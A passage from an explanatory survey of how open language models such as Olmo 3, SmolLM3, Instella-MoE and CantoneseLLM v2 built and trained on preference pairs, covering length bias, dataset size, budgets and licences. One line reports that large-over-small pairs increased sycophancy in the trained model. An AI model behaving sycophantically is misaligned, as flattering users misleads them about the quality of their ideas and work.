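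Combining the two kinds of pair gave the best result, 2.8 points above large-over-small pairs alone. About two thirds of that lead comes from BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the combination scored far above either kind alone. Without this benchmark the lead is about one point. MATH and IFEval give better evidence that the two kinds complement each other. Large-over-small pairs were much better for mathematics, judged pairs were better for following instructions, and the combination kept both strengths.

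None of these benchmarks measures sycophancy, which Blank and colleagues later found that the large-over-small pairs had increased.

### Conversations, length and quantity

Ettinger and colleagues also added 10,000 multi-turn prompts, made by extending prompts from Tülu 3's preference data. In half of them, a model wrote follow-up requests to the original prompt. In the other half, related questions or paraphrases of the prompt served as the earlier turns. The two responses in a pair differ only in the last turn, so the quality of earlier answers can't affect the comparison. These pairs are also ranked by source, with GPT-4o above GPT-3.5 or Qwen3 32B above Qwen3 0.6B. The table does not isolate the effect of these conversations.

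Both the judged pairs and the large-over-small pairs were strongly biased toward longer responses. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the large-over-small pairs. Ettinger and colleagues therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. The student then wrote shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics benchmarks, where longer answers tend to help. They accepted the lower scores because the shorter answers were more usable. The model that wrote shorter answers also improved more under reinforcement learning. They suggest that it made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer at that stage.

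Adding preference pairs raised scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles only up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition were still rising at that point. The team therefore tuned the size of the dataset. The effect of the prompt mix was also hard to predict, since adding more programming prompts made the student worse at programming. The team chose a mix by testing nine hand-made mixes against a nearly uniform random one.

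Geng and Lambert's slides, *Research in the Wild* (2026), list problems that academic experiments had not prepared the team for. Some trained models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. An SFT model that scored lower than another could also end up far ahead of it after DPO, so a developer who picks the SFT model with the best score before DPO may discard the better starting point.

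### SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes an earlier mixture for a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning. For answers without reasoning, the developers used Tülu 3's judged pairs unchanged. For answers with reasoning, they generated large-over-small pairs from the same two Qwen3 models as Olmo 3. SmolLM3 therefore used judged and source-ordered pairs for different modes, while Olmo 3 Instruct used both for the same kind of answer.

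Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with APO instead of DPO because APO was more stable and did better in its internal tests. The choice may matter for this kind of data, since ranking by source lost its advantage when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with other losses. However, they did not test APO, and Hugging Face did not publish separate results for each set of pairs.

After preference training, the model was better at most tasks but worse at handling long documents. The developers traced most of the loss to an earlier stage of training on reasoning, though examples in the preference data were also limited to 24,000 tokens. They recovered the lost performance without new preference data by averaging the weights of several APO models, then combining the result with an earlier checkpoint in a ratio of nine to one.

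### Recipes from 2026

Two open models from 2026 save effort in opposite ways. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reused Olmo 3 Think's pairs unchanged, which saved the cost of building new data, but they had to adapt the training to a different architecture. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Normal training includes a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly across the experts. Plain DPO with this mechanism lowered the model's accuracy, apparently because the mechanism kept changing which experts handled a token. Liu and colleagues fixed this by switching the mechanism off during DPO.

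*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used AI scores because its developers could not afford human labels. They sampled responses to about 61,000 prompts from their own SFT models and had Gemini 3.5 Flash score the responses. They kept a pair only if its two scores differed by at least 1.0.

The developers drew some candidates under a plain system prompt and others under a prompt that asked for longer answers, which they expected to be better. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the judge chose the plain candidate on 54.2 per cent of prompts and the longer one on 19.9 per cent, with ties on the rest. Ranking by system prompt alone would have reversed the judge's order on more than half the prompts. Developers who plan to build the full dataset without a judge can still use one on a sample to test an assumed source order at low cost.

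Despite this result, CantoneseLLM v2's developers required the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one. Length therefore always predicts the label in their data, and a model could easily learn it as a shortcut. Olmo 3's developers instead limited the difference in length between the two responses.

### What a fixed budget buys

Most comparisons of human and synthetic preference data use equal numbers of pairs. Banerjee and colleagues instead compared the two at equal budgets, from $100 to $1,000, and added a $13,000 budget for human data only. They assumed that each human pair cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. Synthetic pairs cost 1.02 cents each for a helpfulness task and 1.94 cents for summarization. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

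Banerjee and colleagues used Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model to write synthetic conversations and responses, and Qwen3 32B to choose between the responses. They then fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO on the response pairs. They used gpt-oss-20b to compare the fine-tuned models' answers with reference answers from human-labelled datasets.

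At every budget where both were tested, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or fell. Olmo 3's win rate for helpfulness dropped from 87.6 per cent at a smaller budget to 79.4 per cent at $1,000, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent.

Models trained on human data improved more slowly but for longer. On helpfulness, Llama and Qwen overtook their best synthetic-data results with $13,000 worth of pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset labelled by trained annotators under explicit guidelines, but Olmo did not. On summarization, all three students still did worse with human data than with synthetic data. Small amounts of human data could also make a model worse. Qwen's win rate fell from 41 per cent before training to 20 per cent with 230 human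 pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to recover.

The type of human data mattered a great deal. Pairs based on Reddit scores left all three students worse than before training. A comment's score also depends on humor and visibility, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

The experiment probably overstates the value of synthetic preference labels. A $100 budget bought 76 human examples for SFT but about 9,800 synthetic ones, which were written by a model that already worked as an assistant. A pretrained model can learn a lot by imitating that many good answers, regardless of how they are ranked within each pair. Banerjee and colleagues did not report how much of the gain came from DPO. Starting from a model already trained with SFT would give a better estimate of what preference pairs add.

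Splitting the budget between human and synthetic pairs did not help either. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95 to 99 per cent of $13,000 on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. Because synthetic pairs are cheap, every mixture contained nearly as many human pairs as the full budget could buy, plus thousands of synthetic ones. Yet Llama's win rate for summarization was 52 to 56 per cent with the mixtures, compared with 59 per cent for human data alone and 72 per cent for the best synthetic set. The trained models may have had trouble learning from answers in two different styles. Olmo 3 did gain from mixing sources, but models wrote both of its sets. Neither experiment tested a small number of human pairs aimed at a known weakness.

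### Licences

A developer may also have to rule out some teachers for legal reasons. The LLM-jp-4 project's licensing rules exclude GPT models, among others. A team following those rules could not copy Olmo 3's judged pairs, which depend on GPT-4.1, or the multi-turn pairs with responses from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. It could still build the large-over-small pairs, because Qwen3 32B has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

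Data generated with open teachers can still carry restrictions. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with public weights, but they plan to release their synthetic pairs for non-commercial research only, because the collection of invented personas they used to vary the conversations has a licence that forbids commercial use.
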